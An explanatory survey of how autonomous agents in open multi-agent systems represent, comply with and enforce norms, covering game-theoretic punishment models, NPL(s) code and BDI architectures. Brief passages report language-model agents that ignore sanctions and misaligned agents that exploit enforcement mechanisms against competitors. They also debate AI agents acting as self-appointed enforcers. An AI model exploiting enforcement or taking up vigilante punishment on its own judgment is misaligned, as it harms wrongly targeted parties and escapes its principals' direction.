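# Autonomous agents in open multi-agent systems, and how they recognise and enforce norms

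## What an open multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs, or agents, that interact with one another. It is open when different people or organisations have built the agents, when agents can join and leave while the system runs, and when their inner workings are not public. The usual example is an electronic marketplace, where software buys and sells for competing firms. Other examples are peer-to-peer networks and Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents. Nobody in such a system can simply order the agents to behave, so much of the research on these systems concerns norms, which are shared standards of conduct that agents are able to break. This research is mostly in computer science and borrows from sociology, law and logic.

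One example of an open multi-agent system is a trading platform for industrial parts, where several firms have each connected an agent that posts offers, reads other agents' offers and makes deals. One firm's agent offers a water pump that it describes as new, and another firm's agent has to decide whether to buy it. The platform has a norm against false descriptions, but the pump may not be new.

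### Agents and autonomy

Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, reports general consent that autonomy is central to the notion and little agreement past that point. Wooldridge's own definition is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. Three functions make this more exact. Let $S$ be the set of states the environment can be in, $P$ the set of percepts the agent's sensors can deliver, $I$ the set of the agent's internal states, and $A$ the set of actions in its repertoire. Then:

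$$see: S \to P \qquad next: I \times P \to I \qquad action: I \to A$$

In each cycle the agent senses the environment, revises its internal state accordingly, and uses that state to select an action. The internal state includes the agent's beliefs. In one simple kind of agent, these are a database of logical formulas, which may include "valve 221 is open" when the valve is shut. The agent's capabilities are the set $A$. Goals have no symbol here; they are the objectives that the designer wrote the action function to serve. *A Norm-Based Approach for the Modeling of Open Multiagent Systems* (Felicíssimo, Lucena and Briot, 2009) combines these three elements, describing agents as pursuing their own goals on the basis of their own beliefs and capabilities.

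Wooldridge acknowledges that his definition of an agent includes a thermostat. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) list four properties that most people associate with the word "agent": agents act without direct intervention by others, communicate with other agents, respond in time to changes around them, and take the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers go further and describe agents in mental terms such as belief and intention.

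Whether that is mere anthropomorphism depends on what else we know about the machine. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one could describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, because everybody already understands the switch. They also quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who held that ascribing mental qualities helps most with machines whose structure is incompletely known. Buyers on the parts platform cannot inspect a seller's agent, so an account of what it believes and wants is often the best available guide to what it will do next.

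An autonomous agent controls its own internal state and behaviour. Wooldridge contrasts agents with the objects of ordinary object-oriented software. When another part of the program invokes one of an object's available procedures, the procedure runs, whereas an agent that receives a request decides whether to carry it out. If the buyer's agent asks the seller's agent to hold the pump for two days at the quoted price, the seller's agent can refuse. Calling an agent self-governed emphasises that it chooses its actions by its own criteria. Other agents' expectations affect that choice only as far as those criteria give them weight.

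An autonomous agent can therefore disappoint others by refusing to act, because the act does not serve its goals, or by trying and failing, because it only partly controls its environment. A seller that never ships may have kept the money on purpose or lost its stock in a flood, and other agents may be unable to tell which.

An agent that is autonomous in this sense can still have an owner. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues treat each agent as the representative of a principal, the person or firm behind it. The agent is autonomous towards other agents, but the principal is accountable for the agent's actions and bears the consequences. On the parts platform, the firm would pay any fine.

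Autonomy does not guarantee good conduct. Wooldridge and Jennings list "veracity" (an agent will not knowingly communicate false information) and "benevolence" (agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask) as separate assumptions that a designer may or may not make. Both may be reasonable inside one company's own software, but neither is reasonable between competing firms, where an agent cannot assume that an item offered as "new" is new.

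### What makes a system open

Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a multi-agent system open when it has three features. First, its members' internal architectures are not publicly known. Second, its members are self-interested and need not share a notion of global utility, meaning a single measure of the whole system's performance that they all try to raise. Third, their interactions may always have unanticipated results.

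Artikis and Pitt observe that outsiders have no access to an agent's mental state and can only infer things about it. If others are to verify that an agent follows a norm, the norm must therefore not refer to that state. For example, they could check a norm against false descriptions by comparing the description with the pump, but they could not check a norm against lying, because whether an agent lied depends on what it believed. Breaches are likely because members have no shared utility and may fail to conform, or choose not to, in pursuit of their individual goals.

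Outcomes would still be unpredictable even if every member were honest. Hewitt (1987), in *Organizational Semantics*, gives the example of a bank account that holds 100 and has two users. One asks to withdraw 70 while the other asks to withdraw 80. Whichever request arrives first succeeds, and the other user gets an overdraft notice. The contents of the requests don't determine which arrives first, so no one can deduce from them who will get the money.

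Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been working on such systems for some years. *Open Systems* (Hewitt and de Jong, 1982) predicted that computer applications would come to depend on communication between parts that separate groups had developed independently, for reasons that included competition, differing goals and responsibilities, and geographical distance. The parts would share no global objects and would have only the ability to communicate in common. In the 1987 draft Hewitt added that they would also hold inconsistent beliefs and recommend conflicting actions. For example, a model built to increase profit may imply that a firm should raise a price, while a model built to increase market share may imply that it should not. The two recommendations do not formally contradict each other, but the firm cannot follow both. Hewitt proposed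 negotiation between rival models without a fixed common standard for judging them, and *Offices are Open Systems* (1987) accordingly made due process a central activity of any organisation that handles information. Work on open systems was therefore concerned with procedure and dispute some time before agent researchers took up norms in earnest.

Many writers define openness by a different criterion, that agents may enter or leave at any time. Artikis and Pitt note this usage but leave it out of their own definition, which applies whatever the rules of admission. A system can meet one criterion without the other. A fixed consortium of ten firms with secret software has opaque, self-interested members but no turnover, while a company that starts and stops copies of a single program has frequent turnover but no secrets. There is still good reason to include entry and exit when the subject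 is norms, because newcomers may not know the norms. Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues point out in *How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?* (normative multi-agent systems) that one cannot reasonably expect a foreign agent to know in advance all the norms of the system it enters. For example, a newcomer to the parts platform may come from a market where "new" covers unopened returns, and so describe a part falsely by honest mistake.

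A closed system, at the other extreme, admits no outside agents. Its designers write or choose every member and can build in whatever conduct they like. Between the two, a semi-open system lets any agent join if it follows stated restrictions, or at least promises to. A semi-closed system lets anyone have an agent, but only of a type that the operator has defined. The parts platform would be semi-closed if each firm had to use the operator's standard trading program and could set only its price limits. The usual view is that open systems gain flexibility, closed ones gain stability and trust, and the intermediate forms try to keep some of each. How much a semi-open system gains depends on whether it demands compliance or only a promise, because an agent that has merely promised is as opaque and self-interested as before.

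Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson concluded that a more open society has to rely more on the owners and designers of the individual agents for norm-governed behaviour, whereas in a more closed one the owners and designers of the environment may control it. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) summarises their study.

### Three meanings of "no central control"

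Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues, like many others, describe open systems as having no centralised control. This can mean that there is no central planner, no central monitor or no central enforcer, and switching between these meanings leads to faulty arguments about open systems.

A central planner decides what the agents do, such as which firm sells to which, at what price, and in what order. Almost no open system has one, because agents that accepted such assignments would hardly be pursuing their own goals. A central monitor observes conduct and establishes whether a violation has occurred, and a central enforcer imposes the consequences. A system can have a central monitor or a central enforcer without having both. For example, an operator might keep a complete public log of transactions and leave members to draw their own conclusions, or it might watch nothing and expel agents when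 enough complaints come in.

Existing systems mix these arrangements. Noriega and colleagues describe eBay as a centralised architecture because the marketplace both issues and enforces the rules, yet its buyers and sellers decide for themselves what to trade. Before the Web, people also traded without a formal marketplace over Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which Noriega and colleagues compare with the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Rules apply to such dealings too, but there is no ready means to enforce them, although a government may step in against fraud. Agents who are notionally equal may also elect one of their number to enforce rules they have made jointly, which gives a central enforcer whose authority comes from the members. Who writes a norm is thus a separate question from who enforces it, and a central body can also issue a norm that only peers enforce.

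Suppose that nobody assigns trades on the parts platform. The operator stores every message, so it has a central record that the offer contained the word "new", but it never sees the pump. It can close an account but rarely does. Most of what happens to a seller of misdescribed pumps therefore depends on the other agents. This setting is deliberately hard. Noriega and colleagues remark that parties can do business without an outside body to back their rules, but that this becomes rarer as the stakes rise.

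### Norms, violations and sanctions

Boella and colleagues use "norm" to mean a principle of right action that binds the members of a group and guides their behaviour, rather than an average, as in "rainfall above the norm". A norm against false descriptions can therefore be in force on the platform even if half the sellers exaggerate. Using the library regulations at Imperial College as their example, Jones and Sergot (1995) argued in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* that one needs deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as soon as one has to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is.

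A norm makes conduct obligatory, permitted or prohibited. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists further properties of norms, including an addressee (the agents or roles the norm binds) and the conditions that activate it. The platform's norm binds any agent in the role of seller, becomes active when that agent posts an offer, and prohibits false descriptions of the goods.

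Some notation that Artikis and Pitt report from the work of Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz makes the idea of a violation precise. Write $Able_i(w)$ for the set of actions that agent $i$ is physically capable of performing in state $w$, and $Legal_i(w)$ for the actions that the rules allow it there. Every legal action must be possible, and there must always be at least one:

$$Legal_i(w) \subseteq Able_i(w), \qquad Legal_i(w) \neq \emptyset$$

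A prohibition is a pair $(a, \varphi)$ that forbids action $a$ in exactly the states where condition $\varphi$ holds. For the platform, $a$ is posting a given description, and $\varphi$ is the condition that the description is false of the goods. A violation is any action in $Able_i(w)$ but not in $Legal_i(w)$. Moses and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents comply, which Artikis and Pitt criticise as unsuitable for open systems.

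Obligations and permissions are harder to fit into this scheme. An agent that must ship a pump by Friday violates the obligation by failing to ship it in time, and no single act before the deadline is the violation. Boella and colleagues note that one can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for a permission, such as permission to use a resource, because it does not constrain the agent that holds it.

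Norms often depend on a second kind of rule, which sets what an act counts as. In an example from Artikis and Pitt, a letter with the right wording counts as an offer. On the platform, a record with a price and a description also counts as an offer. Without that convention, the record would only be data in a file, and the norm against false descriptions would not apply to it.

A sanction is a response to compliance or violation that changes its consequences for the agent. A fine, a refusal to deal and exclusion from the platform are all sanctions for misdescribing a pump. Sanctions can also be rewards, and Boella and colleagues mention both punishing violations and rewarding good behaviour. They call norms soft constraints because agents can break them and the system needs some way of dealing with violations.

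### Regimentation and regulation

A system can impose a constraint through regimentation, which makes agents unable to violate it, or through regulation, which leaves them able to violate it but influences their choice, typically by attaching consequences. Noriega and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with drawing this distinction in the field. In the notation above, regimentation shrinks $Able_i(w)$ until it equals $Legal_i(w)$, while regulation leaves the gap between the two sets and changes what happens to an agent that acts within it.

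Where regimentation works, there are no violations to detect and no disputes about who committed them. It also does not depend on what the agents understand. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) distinguishes "norm-unaware" agents, which external agencies may regiment into compliance, from "norm-aware" agents, which choose whether to comply according to their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Only regimentation is sure to work on an agent that does not consider consequences.

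Making violations impossible also has drawbacks. Noriega and colleagues observe that a constraint nobody can violate seems less like a norm than a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. They consider regulation the form of control that respects autonomy. Felicíssimo, Lucena and Briot object that electronic institutions, systems that lead agents through fixed protocols, require designers to define every possible interaction beforehand and leave outside agents free only to accept or reject a protocol.

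The more basic limit is that software can control only what happens inside the computational system, which Noriega and colleagues separate from what lies outside it. A bank's software can guarantee that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so that part of the customer's conduct can only be regulated. The same distinction applies to the parts platform. Its software can refuse an offer that has no price, or one from an unregistered agent, and those rules then need no enforcement. It can even require every seller to fill in a field marked "condition". But because the software handles only messages, it cannot check whether a pump in a warehouse is new, and so cannot evaluate $\varphi$. A seller can enter "new" for a used pump, and the first agent able to find out is usually the buyer, after paying for it.

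## Why agents must respond to each other's violations

The argument for peer enforcement, in which ordinary members detect and sanction violations, is that often nobody else in an open system can stop them. Suppose a buyer pays for a new pump and receives a used one, and only the buyer and seller know. If the buyer says nothing and goes on trading, the seller keeps the extra money and has an incentive to do the same again.

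### From conflicting goals to peer enforcement

Norms exist partly to prevent conflicts between agents, but López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, point out that they also cause them. In their model, an agent joins a society when membership helps its important goals at least as much as the society's norms hinder them, and joining for this reason does not commit it to obeying every norm. They give three reasons to expect deliberate violations: a norm may conflict with the agent's own goals, two norms within a society may conflict with each other, and an agent may belong to several societies at once. For example, a seller with a warehouse full of refurbished pumps wants to sell them, and that goal conflicts with the norm against false descriptions. If the seller also trades on a platform that bans any mention of previous owners, it may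 be unable to obey both sets of rules.

The platform's designer cannot rewrite the competing firms' agents to remove these conflicts, and cannot block violations that the software cannot detect. Norms must therefore be enforced after violations occur. A central authority could do this, but Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems. To verify descriptions on the parts platform, the operator would have to send an inspector to every crate, at a cost that grows with every sale, whereas buyers open their own crates anyway. The operator could instead close the accounts of the sellers with the worst complaints, but it would then depend on buyers to report violations.

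So whether a seller complies depends largely on what it expects other members to do.

### Hadfield and Weingast's model

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) ask how ordinary agents come to punish, and to punish the same conduct, whereas most theories of norms focus on how to get agents to comply. If a group does come to punish the same conduct, compliance follows, because even purely selfish agents avoid conduct that reliably leaves them worse off.

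Their model has one seller and two buyers who trade repeatedly. In each period a buyer can pay a price $P$ for a good it values at $V$, and delivering the good properly costs the seller $c$. Now and then the seller has a chance to save $c$ by cutting a corner with one of the buyers, who then gets nothing of value. There is no court or police force. The buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for one period. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each party gives to the next period's profits compared with this one's. A boycott by both buyers deters the seller if the profit it destroys exceeds the saving:

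$$2\delta(P - c) > c$$

A boycott by one buyer costs the seller half as much as a joint boycott. With illustrative values of $P = 6$, $c = 3$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a lone boycott costs the seller 2.7, which is less than the 3 it saved by cheating, so the cheated buyer cannot deter the seller alone. A joint boycott costs it 5.4, which is more than it saved.

When the cheated buyer stops buying, it may simply be retaliating because it feels wronged. When the other buyer also stops, it is engaging in third-party punishment, because it has lost nothing and is responding to conduct that the group classes as wrongful. A victim's retaliation can belong to the same system if the rest of the group tolerates it only in response to such conduct.

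The classification has to be shared because buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. A buyer that keeps no spare stock may regard a two-day delay as a serious breach, while a buyer with a full warehouse would hardly notice it. Hadfield and Weingast assume that outsiders cannot work out a buyer's private standard with reasonable effort, so the other buyer does not know when to join a boycott and the seller does not know what to avoid. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish. Village elders and merchants' guilds have done this. On the parts platform, the institution could be a published definition of "new" and a panel that rules on doubtful cases. A group without such an institution can still have a shared classification, which its members infer from what others punish.

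No public classification will match a buyer's private standard exactly, so the model also gives the point at which supporting it stops being worthwhile. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an undeterred seller cheats the buyer in a given period, and let $r$ be the share of those cases that the institution would also call wrongful. Boycotting costs the buyer one period of trade, worth $(1-\theta)V - P$ on average. If the boycott establishes deterrence, the buyer gains $r\theta V$ in every later period. It therefore pays to boycott when

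$$r \geq \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \cdot \frac{(1-\theta)V - P}{\theta V}$$

With $V = 10$, $P = 6$, $\theta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the buyer should support an institution that agrees with it in at least one case in nine. With $\delta = 0.5$, the buyer should support only an institution that always agrees with it. Patient agents, and agents often threatened by cheats, have the most reason to accept rules they partly dislike.

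Hadfield and Weingast use this result to explain several features that people associate with law. When rules are general and impersonal, every member can expect some benefit from them. When rules are stable, members can learn something about future boycotts from current ones. Open procedures let members with unusual needs argue for their own view of what is wrongful.

This proves that such an order can persist once it exists, but does not show how a group would establish one. It also assumes that everyone can observe how the seller performed, which they cannot do when the product is a pump in a crate.

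### Why anyone would pay to punish

Suppose that a seller gains 4 by misdescribing a pump, and that each of eight onlookers can impose a loss of 1 on the seller by taking a loss of 0.2. If $k$ of them act, the seller's net gain is $4 - k$. The seller therefore gains nothing by cheating if four onlookers act, and does better by complying if five or more do. If the seller knows only that each onlooker acts with probability $p$, its expected loss from punishment is $8p$, so complying is better when $p$ is above one half. Five onlookers lose only 1 in total when they impose a loss of 5 on the seller.

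Yet none of the eight onlookers has a reason to punish the seller. Punishment will not undo the sale. An onlooker that punishes ends up with $-0.2$ and one that does nothing ends up with 0, whatever the other seven do. The seller can work this out, so it cheats.

Suppose next that deterring future cheats would be worth 1 to each onlooker. If all eight acted, each would be 0.8 better off than if nobody did. But an onlooker that stayed out while the other seven acted would get the full 1. Its own choice affects the outcome only if exactly four others act, and the eight have no obvious way to decide which five should act. This is a free-rider problem, because every onlooker benefits from the punishment but would rather leave it to the others. The 0.2 that each loses by punishing also excludes what it loses by discovering the violation, which may be more.

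People punish strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, which software has only if a designer builds it in. Two others require only that agents pursue their own interests, so they can also apply to software.

One of these is a norm to punish, under which ignoring a violation is itself a violation. An onlooker will punish if it expects to lose more than 0.2 by doing nothing. If each of the other seven would take 0.1 from it, three of them are enough to make it act. Yan and colleagues include such a norm in a short example program. An agent called Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If Alice fails without the excuse of an emergency, the program creates a fine and can then give an agent called Bob two seconds to apply it. If Bob misses that deadline, the program issues a sanction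 to remove Bob from the system. But no norm in the example obliges anyone to carry this out, so the obligations end after two steps.

Adding a third step would only move the gap up a level. A group can close it with a single norm that makes every failure to punish a violation that agents must punish, including the failure to punish an agent that itself failed to punish. An agent does best to follow this norm if it expects the others to follow it. If it expects nobody to follow it, it does best to do nothing, so the norm can keep enforcement going but cannot start it.

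Hadfield and Weingast's own explanation is that agents punish to signal that they still support the rules. In their model, neither buyer can be sure that the public classification still suits the other. A buyer that doesn't join a boycott therefore reveals that it no longer supports the rules. After that, nobody expects an effective boycott again, and the seller cheats freely. Each buyer would rather lose one period of trade than let this happen. The argument is strong for two buyers because deterrence needs both of them, but it is weaker for eight onlookers, since three can drop out before the seller has any reason to cheat. In larger groups, the signal works only if members treat each abstention as a warning that others will follow.

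### The capacities an agent needs

All of this depends on what the agents can do. To avoid conduct that others will punish, an agent must recognise which norms are in force and which of its possible acts they cover, and then decide whether to comply. A seller may know the norm against false descriptions but not realise that other members consider it false to describe a refurbished pump as "as new". For the threat of punishment to be real, agents must also detect violations, choose a response and carry it out. If an agent detects violations but responds to them at random, the seller has no reason to change.

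Yan and colleagues similarly say that an agent should be able to represent norms, recognise new ones, recognise the actions that norms affect, reason about norms, and decide whether to comply. Where a system relies on sanctions, they say the agent should also be able to identify compliance and violation, choose the most suitable sanction for the circumstances, and apply it.

An earlier, shorter list by Hollander and Wu (2011) divides the abilities differently. Their normative agent represents norms in a form it can reason about and revise, infers the norms of others from observation and interaction, passes norms on, and sanctions agents that break them if the norms require it. They treat sanctioning as one ability where Yan and colleagues see three, so their list does not show that an agent can notice a violation and then pick a useless response. Yan and colleagues leave out passing norms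 on, which matters in an open system because newcomers keep arriving and somebody has to tell or show them the norms. Hollander and Wu also warn against mistaking an individual's private rule for a norm. If one buyer always refuses deliveries on Mondays, that is not evidence that the platform forbids them.

Both lists describe sanctioning from the side of the agent that punishes. The agent being punished needs what Gillian Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust its conduct. For example, a seller whose orders fall by half has to notice the drop, trace it to last month's pump descriptions rather than its prices, and change the descriptions. In 2026, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed measuring this competence by comparing how well an agent does across the groups it might enter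 with how well it would do if it already knew each group's norms and likely sanctions. Some shortfall is unavoidable when an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished.

A highly competent agent may still violate norms. For example, a seller may lie about its pumps to buyers who never complain, while describing them honestly to buyers who do.

A sanction must also take away something the target cares about. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which most of the agents that received a sanction went on to commit another crime, with a median gap of one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and it reasoned about being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. Because one agent accounts for nearly all the cases, the result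 is weak evidence of how language-model agents respond to sanctions in general. But it does show how the eight onlookers' sanctions can fail. Their eight units of loss deter a seller that wants money, but may not deter an agent that wants conflict.

Refusing to deal with an agent has the advantage of working whatever the agent wants, because an agent with no trading partners has no one to cheat. Sanctions can also affect the organisation that runs the agent. A firm that has to pay its agent's fines has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that courts, contracts and liability still apply to these organisations, and in one of its studies an operator, not an agent, was responsible for the cheating.

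### Objections to peer enforcement

Where software can check the conduct itself, better prevention would remove the need for agents to respond to violations, and clever design can extend prevention further. For example, the operator could hold the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the pump is new. But then a dishonest buyer can claim that a new pump is used, and the platform still has no way to inspect the pump.

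Developers might also prevent violations by building agents that accept the law as binding and obey it without any threat of sanctions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers this approach, and doubts that the threat of sanctions will deter AI agents, since their motivations may differ markedly from those of people and companies. Law-abiding agents would be welcome on the parts platform, but buyers could not tell them apart from agents that merely claim to be law-abiding, and a firm that expects to profit from cheating has little reason to build one. Even a willing agent must learn how the group applies its norms to unforeseen cases, and one of the main ways to learn this is from other members' reactions.

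Another objection is that agents need only choose their partners by reputation. Buyers would avoid sellers with bad records out of prudence, and nobody would have to punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, count withdrawn cooperation and reputational penalties as forms of collective punishment, so on their account this is already peer enforcement. That reply is partly a matter of definition, since a buyer that avoids a seller to protect itself makes no sacrifice and faces no free-rider problem. But the objection holds only for violations that predict bad treatment of the next customer. If a seller cheats only small one-time customers, a large regular buyer has no self-interested reason to leave. Reputation also depends on somebody taking the trouble to report violations, and on a shared idea of what deserves a bad report.

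The most disputed objection is that artificial agents should not punish anyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to adopt "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" as a goal, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A model may take such considerations into account only to follow legitimate instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the general approach by saying that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention the enforcement rule among the changes listed for the August 2026 revision of the specification.

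Letting agents punish each other also carries practical risks. A punishing agent may be mistaken about the facts or the norm, and it can repeat the mistake very quickly. It may also be dishonest. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell take the opposite side, arguing that AI agents should take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. Much of the pressure on firms to behave well comes from customers and suppliers who would stop dealing with them if they didn't. If AI agents replace those people and deal with anyone who offers a good price, human firms have less reason to comply. A purchasing agent that ignores its suppliers' conduct would therefore change the norms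 that people live under, even though nobody had decided to change them.

They want an agent to apply the community's classification rather than political or moral opinions of its own, and to consult an institution set up to answer such questions when the classification is unclear. In one of their examples, an agent that buys for a large retailer learns that a supplier may not have paid its taxes. How it should respond may depend on whether a court has ruled or people have only made accusations on social media.

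*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes further limits on punishment. An agent that observes a breach reports it, and other agents act only after someone has verified the report. Each then lowers the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it once the offender has put things right. These limits guard against hasty and excessive punishment, although the paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether signals of disapproval change an AI agent's later conduct.

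The two positions overlap when a retailer instructs its agent not to buy from suppliers that ignore court orders. The agent can then refuse those suppliers without adopting any goal of its own, which OpenAI's rule appears to allow. Without such an instruction, an agent following OpenAI's approach should not take up enforcement by itself, whereas Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to treat punishing violators as something the community expects of them. Relying on instructions avoids self-appointed enforcers, but it leaves firms with a free-rider problem, because each retailer wants suppliers to respect the courts but would save money if only its competitors told their agents to insist on it.

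## Representing a norm and deciding whether to comply

Suppose a retailer tells its purchasing agent not to buy from suppliers that ignore court orders. The agent can follow this norm only if its program represents whom the norm binds, when it applies, what it requires or forbids, and what happens to an agent that breaks it. The agent can use the same information to check its plans against the norm before acting and to work out whether it would benefit from a violation.

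### The parts of a norm

One language for writing norms in this form is NPL(s), which Yan and colleagues made by adding sanctions to an older normative programming language, NPL. Each norm has a name, a condition that activates it and a consequence. The consequence can be an obligation with four parts:

$$obligation(a, m, g, d)$$

Here $a$ is the agent that the norm binds, $g$ is the state it must bring about, $d$ is the deadline, and $m$ is a condition that must stay true for the obligation to stand. Suppose a norm on the parts platform requires a seller to ship a pump within two days of receiving payment. Payment activates the norm, $a$ is the seller, $g$ is that the pump has shipped, $d$ is the end of the second day, and $m$ might be that the buyer has not cancelled. The obligation ends as fulfilled if the pump ships in time, unfulfilled if the deadline comes first, and inactive if the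 buyer cancels.

Other notations add further parts. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno) also lists a norm's beneficiaries, who may have a claim to compensation if the addressee doesn't comply, and its exceptions, which are circumstances in which nobody may punish the addressee. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) distinguishes a general norm from the specific copies it produces. The platform has one shipping norm, but a seller with thirty paid orders has thirty obligations, and it can meet some and miss others. The paper also allows numerical constraints in a norm, so one prohibition could cover every discount above 30 per cent.

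Prohibitions are harder to express in NPL, where a programmer must either make the forbidden act impossible or oblige an agent to deal with it. The platform cannot block false descriptions, so the programmer would have to write its norm against them as an obligation on another agent, presumably the buyer that opens the crate.

### A worked example in NPL(s)

The example in which Alice misses a deadline and Bob has to impose the fine consists of two norms and two sanction rules. It opens with `norm n1: v1(X) & X > 5`, which names the norm and gives its activation condition. The norm becomes active when the program holds a fact `v1(X)` with X greater than 5, such as `v1(20)`. The example is abstract, so `v1` has no further meaning.

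The next line, `-> obligation(alice,true, b(0), '3 seconds')`, requires Alice to bring about the state b(0) within three seconds. The condition $m$ is "true", so nothing can cancel the obligation. The norm ends with `if unfulfilled: sr1(alice,X)`, which passes Alice's name and the number 20 to a sanction rule if she fails to do so in time.

That rule begins `sanction-rule sr1(A,V) : not emergency(A)`, which checks whether the program has recorded that Alice is in an emergency. If it hasn't, the rule's second half, `-> sanction(A,fine(V))`, records a fine of 20 for Alice. The fine has not yet been collected.

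Bob's norm starts with `norm n2: sanction(A,fine(X)) & extra(C)`. It becomes active when a fine exists and the program holds a fact called extra, which supplies a multiplier. Without that fact, the norm stays inactive, and Alice's fine remains on record but nobody has to act on it. With a multiplier of 10, the consequence `-> obligation(bob,true, apply_fine(A,X*C), '2 seconds')` gives Bob two seconds to fine Alice 200. If he misses the deadline, the norm calls a rule named sr2, which has no conditions and creates a sanction to remove Bob from the system.

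The NPL(s) interpreter only computes which sanctions are due. An agent such as Bob then has to read the result and act on it, or the surrounding software can do so automatically, as a traffic camera issues fines.

Some earlier languages wrote the sanction into the norm itself or treated it as another obligation. Keeping it separate lets several norms share a sanction rule and lets the sanction depend on circumstances. Yan and colleagues used separate sanction rules in a control program for a laboratory plant that bottles yoghurt. A valve agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve. If the bottles come out wrong and the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the agent in charge of the filling station tells it to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the station's agent orders the valve to clean itself. These sanctions are close to repairs, and the design assumes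 that agents will obey orders to carry them out. The example shows that the language can express sanctions that depend on an agent's record, but a plant whose agents all serve one operator is a much easier setting than a market of competing firms.

### Norms that violations trigger

Bob's norm is a secondary norm. In López y López and colleagues' framework, the activation condition of a secondary norm includes the fulfilment or violation of another norm, called the primary norm. For example, an employer has a duty to pay employees once they have done their work, and an airline has a duty to find its passengers somewhere to stay if their plane cannot take off.

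An enforcement norm is a secondary norm activated by a violation of the primary norm. It is addressed to the agents responsible for punishing, and its required goals include every punishment listed in the primary norm. Because the two norms have to match, a seller can read in advance how it will be punished for a false description, and the punishing agent can read what it must do and the limits of its authority. For example, a buyer that may refuse to trade with a dishonest seller for one month has no authority under that norm to damage the seller's other business.

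### Fixed orders of priority

Many agents that decide whether to follow a norm use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent explicitly represents what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it would like to achieve (desires) and what it has committed to doing (intentions). It updates its beliefs from what it perceives, selects desires it can achieve, and commits to plans for achieving them. Architectures differ mainly in where norms enter this cycle and how much of it they can change.

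*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations as a fourth component. Each component consists of if-then rules. The agent starts with a set of observations and applies one rule at a time, adding each conclusion to the set. It can apply a rule only if the rule's condition is in the set and its conclusion does not contradict the set. Every rule has a priority number, and the agent always applies the available rule with the lowest number.

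Suppose a seller observes that its pump is refurbished. It has an obligation to describe refurbished pumps as refurbished and a desire to describe every pump as new. If it considers obligations first, it adds "describe it as refurbished" to the set, then discards the desire because it contradicts the set. If it considers desires first, it discards the obligation instead and falsely describes the pump as new.

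Beliefs always take priority, since an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. That leaves six possible orders for obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, call an agent social if its obligations override its desires, and selfish if the reverse is true. An agent is stable if its existing intentions override both its desires and its obligations.

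BOID's social agents can also be stable, so they do not always choose actions that fulfil their obligations, although Yan and colleagues describe them as doing so. If the seller already intended to list the pump as new when it learned of the norm, it would go ahead unless something made it reconsider. In the 2001 paper's example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit their mother goes to the cinema.

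A fixed order also ignores how much is at stake. A social seller will give up any profit to satisfy the most trivial norm, while a selfish one will break an important norm for a small gain unless it has a stronger desire to avoid the sanction. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that BOID has had little practical use. They attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the amount of computation that richer logics need, and designers' difficulty in foreseeing how large sets of rules will interact.

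### Filtering actions and rewriting plans

According to Yan and colleagues, agents built on the NoA architecture exclude any action that violates a norm they have adopted, so the seller never considers listing a refurbished pump as "new". This amounts to regimentation inside the agent. A later version of NoA marks such actions as violations but lets the agent choose them.

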